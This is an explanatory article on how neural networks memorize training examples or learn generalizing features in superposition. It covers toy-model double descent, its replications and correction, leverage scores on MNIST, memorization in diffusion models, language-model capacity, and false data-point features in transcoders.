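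The memorizing models should have a loss close to 1 on new examples. A new example that shares a feature with a stored one typically overlaps with it by only about 0.08, too little to overcome the negative biases, so the output is zero. The generalizing models can do only slightly better. Five features account for about 0.05 percent of an average example's squared length, so even reconstructing all five perfectly would barely reduce the loss. The change in what the model stores is therefore much more striking than the improvement in its predictions.

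To check whether the bump occurred only with two hidden dimensions, Henighan and colleagues varied the number of dimensions along with the number of examples, training four models for each combination. Adding data made test loss worse in some ranges, and adding hidden dimensions made it worse in others. Training was also much more consistent in models with more than three hidden dimensions, so optimization difficulties in two dimensions cannot explain all of the double descent.

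Weight decay and training time affected the bump as they had in earlier work on double descent. In models with four hidden dimensions, lower weight decay made it larger, and raising weight decay from 0.01 to 1.0 removed it. Longer training also made the bump larger. A model needs large weights to hold many examples in a small space, so it makes sense that penalizing them would discourage memorization.

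The bump appears even though the data contains no wrong labels, since the model's target is its own input. Henighan and colleagues attribute it to compression. Two numbers cannot encode 10,000 features without loss, so some reconstruction error is unavoidable, and in their account this error takes the place of label noise.

Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the spike doesn't require random noise. One of their three conditions for it in linear regression is that even the best available model leaves some error on the training examples. That error can be entirely predictable. The best two-dimensional model of the toy data ignores nearly every feature, so it leaves a large error on almost every example. A model that memorizes its training set fits those errors too.

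### The "naive" theory of overfitting

From these results, Henighan and colleagues proposed a "naive mechanistic theory of overfitting and memorization", in which models overfit when they use data-point features instead of generalizing features. They expected the theory to be too simple but thought it might point to something useful, and they said the most obvious open question was whether it applies to real models. The summary on Anthropic's website is less cautious, stating that overfitting "corresponds to storing data points, rather than features, in superposition".

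Schaeffer and colleagues reject the division between the two kinds of features, because data-point features can generalize and often do. When a linear regression has fewer examples than parameters, its solution depends on the inner products between training examples, which measure how similar they are. The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the stored examples. When there are more examples than parameters, the usual solution depends instead on how the input features vary together. But the matrices behind these two solutions have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so they describe the same variation in the data. A regression that relies only on stored examples can therefore predict new cases well.

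Stored examples are useless for prediction in the toy model because a new example has almost nothing in common with any of them. But a new sentence or photograph usually has a lot in common with earlier ones, so a network that stored them individually might still do well on new ones. This is a strong objection to the theory as a general account of overfitting, but it doesn't affect the toy results.

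## Replications, the July 2023 correction and tests in other networks

The toy result depended on careful tuning, so it was important for others to try to reproduce it, and two outside researchers did. Jermyn reran Henighan and colleagues' main experiment with two hidden dimensions and found the same three regimes, but at different dataset sizes. The messy middle regime ran from about 100 to 20,000 examples, compared with about 700 to 5,000 in the paper.

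The test losses differed far more. Jermyn's rose as high as 5,000 in the middle regime, compared with about 1.01 in the paper. Every example has length 1, so a loss of 5,000 means the model's outputs typically missed their targets by about 70 times the targets' length. Jermyn repeated the runs, got the same discrepancy and could not find its cause. Henighan and colleagues suspected that some training setting differed but did not identify which one.

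Jermyn's biases also peaked at about three times the size of those in the paper, which may be part of the explanation. A memorizing model uses large biases to cancel large raw outputs, so a new example for which they don't cancel can produce a very large error. The height of the bump therefore seems to depend heavily on details of training.

Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, used 1,000 features instead of 10,000, made each one ten times as common, and still found the bump. It also appeared with other loss functions and with a ReLU between the layers, and he concluded that it was a fairly regular phenomenon.

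### What sets the switch point

Jermyn asked what determines the dataset size at which models start to learn generalizing features. "Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent" suggests two possible answers. One is that memorization fails when the training set gets too large, for example because weight decay keeps the weights too small to represent every example separately. Stronger weight decay should then make models switch from memorizing to generalizing at a smaller dataset size. The other is that a model can learn a feature only after seeing it several times in different combinations, because until then it cannot distinguish the feature from those that appear with it. The switch should then depend on how often each feature appears, which is $T(1-S)$ times on average for $T$ examples and sparsity $S$.

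The evidence favored the second explanation. Changing the sparsity moved the switch, but changing the weight decay did not. Models with very different sparsities began to learn generalizing features when each feature had appeared about 10 times. At the paper's sparsity of 0.999, that takes about 10,000 examples, between the 5,000 in the paper and the 20,000 in Jermyn's replication. Hobbhahn's models fit the rule too. *More findings on maximal data dimension*, a post by Hobbhahn, reports that their bump came at a tenth of the original dataset size, as expected if features are ten times as common.

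The rule worked less well in models with more hidden dimensions, and Jermyn thought that more might be going on.

### One repeated example

Jermyn also tested training sets that contain duplicates. With 30,000 examples, a model normally learns five generalizing features and arranges them in a pentagon. When one example appeared 5 times, the model represented that example in its own direction and kept only four of the generalizing features. Each additional repeated example displaced another generalizing feature. When there were more than five repeated examples, the model stored five of them and no generalizing features. Two or three repeats of an example had no such effect.

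A rough estimate of the number of repeats needed comes from comparing how much each option reduces the training loss. Let $n$ be the number of features and $A$ the typical size of an active one. A feature appears in about $T(1-S)$ examples, so learning it saves about $AT(1-S)$. An example has about $n(1-S)$ active features, so memorizing one that appears $R$ times saves about $RnA(1-S)$. Memorizing the example saves more when

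$$R > \frac{T}{n}$$

With 30,000 examples and 10,000 features, the threshold is 3 repeats, consistent with Jermyn's result. In a wider test, the boundary followed $R = 0.4\,T/n$ when $T/n$ was large, but models needed more than $T/n$ repeats when $T/n$ was small. The results were noisy, and some models near the boundary memorized the example and later forgot it.

The displacement that Hernandez and colleagues could only infer in language models is directly visible here.

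### The July 2023 correction

In July 2023, Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan returned to the middle regime in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The regime had worried them because they understand neural networks in terms of linear features in superposition, and a model they could not describe this way might have been a counterexample.

They found that the regime was an artifact of failed optimization. When they trained models with a variety of learning rates, the memorizing solution had the lowest training loss for datasets of up to about 500,000 examples, and the generalizing solution had the lowest for larger datasets. This abrupt switch produces a kink in a plot of the lowest training loss. They attributed the failure to the small number of hidden dimensions and expected it to be much less common in realistic models.

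They also found that as the dataset grows from about 1,000 to 500,000 examples, models gradually shift from storing individual examples to storing clusters of examples that share features. According to the note, exact memorization is possible below 1,000 examples because the examples very probably have no features in common. That is true of any given pair, but in a set of 1,000, each example shares a feature with about 10 others on average. In a set of 500,000, each shares a feature with about 5,000 others. A direction that represents such a cluster is partway between a data-point feature and a generalizing one.

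The correction weakens the paper's claim that double descent occurs as the model switches from storing examples to storing features. It suggests that the original switch, at 5,000 to 20,000 examples, was where the optimizer began to find the generalizing solution. That solution fit the training data better than memorizing only when the dataset was about 25 to 100 times larger. Jermyn's rule of 10 appearances would then describe what this training procedure finds, and the models just beyond the switch would have generalized only because the optimizer had not found a memorizing solution with lower loss. This is an inference, but it is supported by Jermyn's earlier observation that some models trained on 10,000 examples briefly learned generalizing features and then lost them, as expected if memorizing gave a lower training loss.

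The note discusses only training loss, so it does not show whether test loss peaks in well-optimized models, or where. The bump persists in models with more hidden dimensions and grows with longer training, which suggests that it is more than an optimization failure. But those experiments did not include the search over learning rates that revealed the problem in models with two hidden dimensions.

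### Is storing examples a mistake?

When the paper came out, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, questioned whether the memorizing models were failing to generalize at all. The data can be described as combinations of 10,000 sparse features, or as $T$ features that each occur in one example. When $T$ is below 10,000, the second description explains the training set equally well with fewer features. The first is correct only because the experimenters generated the data that way, which is information the model doesn't have. A model that stores examples applies nothing it learns from one example to the others, but when examples have almost no features in common, a model that stores features can transfer little either.

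Olah replied that only the generalizing solution did better than chance on new data, but agreed that storing examples could be a reasonable hypothesis for the network. How much this matters depends on what natural data is like. Olah's intuition was that language has an enormous number of extremely rare features, such as particular people, restaurants and street intersections, many of which occur in fewer than one in 10 million tokens. Repeated text also puts parts of a large dataset in the small-data regime.

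The point about repetition is the stronger of the two. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens appears 10,000 times in 100 billion tokens, whereas Jermyn's models began to generalize at 10 appearances. Only features about a thousand times rarer would appear about as few times as those in the toy models that memorized.

Olah and a commenter also disagreed about what counts as memorization. The commenter argued that a widely quoted Bible verse is a real property of the data, much like a common two-word phrase, because new documents will contain it too. On the commenter's view, a model memorizes only when it learns something about its training set that is not true of the wider distribution. Olah used the word more neutrally, for a model's ability to recite a long passage from its opening words. In the simplest mechanism Olah imagined, a feature responds to one exact sequence of tokens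 and predicts the next token. Olah thought that language models should memorize the Bible and Shakespeare in this sense, so such memorization need not be overfitting.

The same discussion also covered counterfactual memorization, which measures how much worse a model does on a document when that document is left out of training. A list of random codes scores high, while a page that repeats one word scores low. The measure works poorly for near-duplicates, because removing one copy of a passage changes little if a thousand others remain. Removing every document that contains the passage, or even every document on its topic, brings the measurement closer to one of generalization. The line between memorization and generalization is partly a matter of definition.

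### Looking for memorized digits

Olah also looked for memorized examples in a slightly more realistic network, a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with one hidden layer of 512 units. A real image may activate several features, so Olah scored each image $i$ by the direction $v$ that most sets it apart from the others:

$$D_i^* = \max_{v}\, \frac{(h_i^T v)^2}{\lVert H^T v\rVert^2}$$

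where $h_i$ is the image's hidden vector and the columns of $H$ are the hidden vectors of all the images.

Most images had similar scores, but a few scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones. These few tended to be strange-looking digits. Olah was tempted to think that the network had memorized them as special cases, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

Hobbhahn reproduced the curve but found reasons for caution. The curve had almost the same shape in a randomly initialized network as in a trained one, and the two networks ranked the images similarly. Stronger weight decay, which should discourage memorization, barely changed the curve. Hobbhahn had also expected misclassified training images to have low scores, but in the trained network they were spread almost evenly across the range of scores.

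The mathematics helps explain this. The formula for the score reduces to

$$D_i^* = h_i^T (HH^T)^{-1} h_i$$

whenever the inverse exists. Statisticians call this quantity leverage, and it measures how unusual an input is compared with the rest. A strange digit can have high leverage in a network that has learned nothing, so a high score alone is not evidence of memorization. The change in score during training would be more informative.

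### Stored examples in image generators

Better evidence for stored examples comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, analyzed a two-layer denoising autoencoder, a network trained to recover clean inputs from noisy copies:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1^T x)$$

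They proved that if the network has at least as many hidden units as training examples, and the examples are well enough separated, the training loss has a local minimum at which each example has its own column in the weight matrices and any remaining columns are zero. Without weight decay, and for examples of length 1, each stored column is the example divided by $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. At $\sigma = 0.2$, the network therefore returns a clean training example at about 96 percent of its original size.

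The theorem requires every pair of examples to point more than 90 degrees apart, which is possible for at most $d+1$ examples in $d$ dimensions. Zhang and colleagues say this condition mainly simplifies the proof. In their experiments, a network trained on 5 photographs of faces stored the faces in its weights, while one trained on 10,000 learned general statistics of faces. They also proved that a network can store duplicated examples in some columns and learn general structure in the others, much as Jermyn's model did with its repeated example.

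These networks store examples without superposition, because each stored example has its own hidden unit, as in the lookup table that Henighan and colleagues considered too wasteful for memorizing text. The results support the idea that networks devote directions to individual training examples, but not that those directions overlap. They also don't cover the double descent peak, because they include only networks with at least as many hidden units as examples and networks with far fewer.

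The theory predicts that a memorized image will strongly activate a few units, while other images will activate the units more evenly. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in three image generators, including Stable Diffusion v1.4, and used it to detect memorized images. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other images, they caught 96 percent of the memorized ones in Stable Diffusion, and 91 and 98 percent in the other two models. The pattern is a good sign of memorization, but it does not show that a particular unit stores a particular image. The detection method could also miss examples stored in superposition, which may activate many units at once.

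### Capacity and the peak in language models

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much data a language model can store and compared this with the location of the peak. They trained small models on strings of 64 random tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so any improvement over chance on the training strings must come from memorization.

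The amount stored grew with the size of the dataset and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 strings. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Double descent began where the information in the training set exceeded this capacity, both for random strings and for real text. On text, test loss rose as the dataset approached capacity and fell rapidly beyond it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store its examples separately has to share information between them, which leads to generalization. They offer this as one theory and did not examine how the models represented the text. The clusters in the July 2023 toy models show what such sharing could look like.

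However, sharing cannot explain the fall in test loss on random strings, because new random strings have nothing in common with old ones. The best a model can do on new strings is guess evenly among the 2,048 tokens, so test loss can fall after the peak only because the model makes fewer confident wrong guesses. Similarly, most of the recovery after the toy model's bump is a return to the loss of a model that outputs zeros.

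At the estimated capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, an 800-million-parameter model can hold about 2.9 billion bits. The most harmful pool of repeated text in the 2022 study had 100 million tokens. At a loss of 2.0 nats per token, storing it completely would take about 290 million bits, a tenth of the model's capacity, yet Hernandez and colleagues found damage equivalent to losing about half of the model's parameters. Models may store text much less efficiently after training on it 100 times than after the very long training that Morris and colleagues used, or the harm may come from more than lost storage space.

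### Data-point features that the model lacks

Researchers looking for data-point features in a large language model would probably use a tool such as a transcoder, a second network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input using features of which only a few are active at a time. They would then study the transcoder's features instead of the original layer. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) showed that a transcoder can contain data-point features that the original model lacks.

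The model in this demonstration computes the absolute value of each input separately, so it has not memorized anything. The transcoder recovered this calculation almost exactly when it was trained on ordinary random inputs. Olah made 5 percent of its training inputs identical, with the value 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder then developed a feature that responded to this input and produced the whole answer at once. Its features for the three individual positions shifted so that they no longer responded to the repeated input.

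The penalty that keeps few features active causes this effect. Handling the repeated input correctly takes three active features, while a single data-point feature can do the same job. Olah found that the effect depends on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

The false feature gives the right answer for the repeated input but misrepresents how the model works. Suppose it adds the first three inputs, subtracts 2 and sends the result to all three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 1), it correctly produces (1, 1, 1). If the first input drops to 0.9, the original model produces (0.9, 1, 1), while this feature produces (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

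Finding a data-point feature with a transcoder therefore does not prove that the original model memorized the example, particularly if the example was common in the transcoder's training data. One check is to compare how the outputs of the model and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. When Olah added a penalty for differences in these responses, the false feature disappeared, although the features for the three positions remained slightly distorted. Olah presented the work as preliminary and did not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition would add small responses that a transcoder should not copy.
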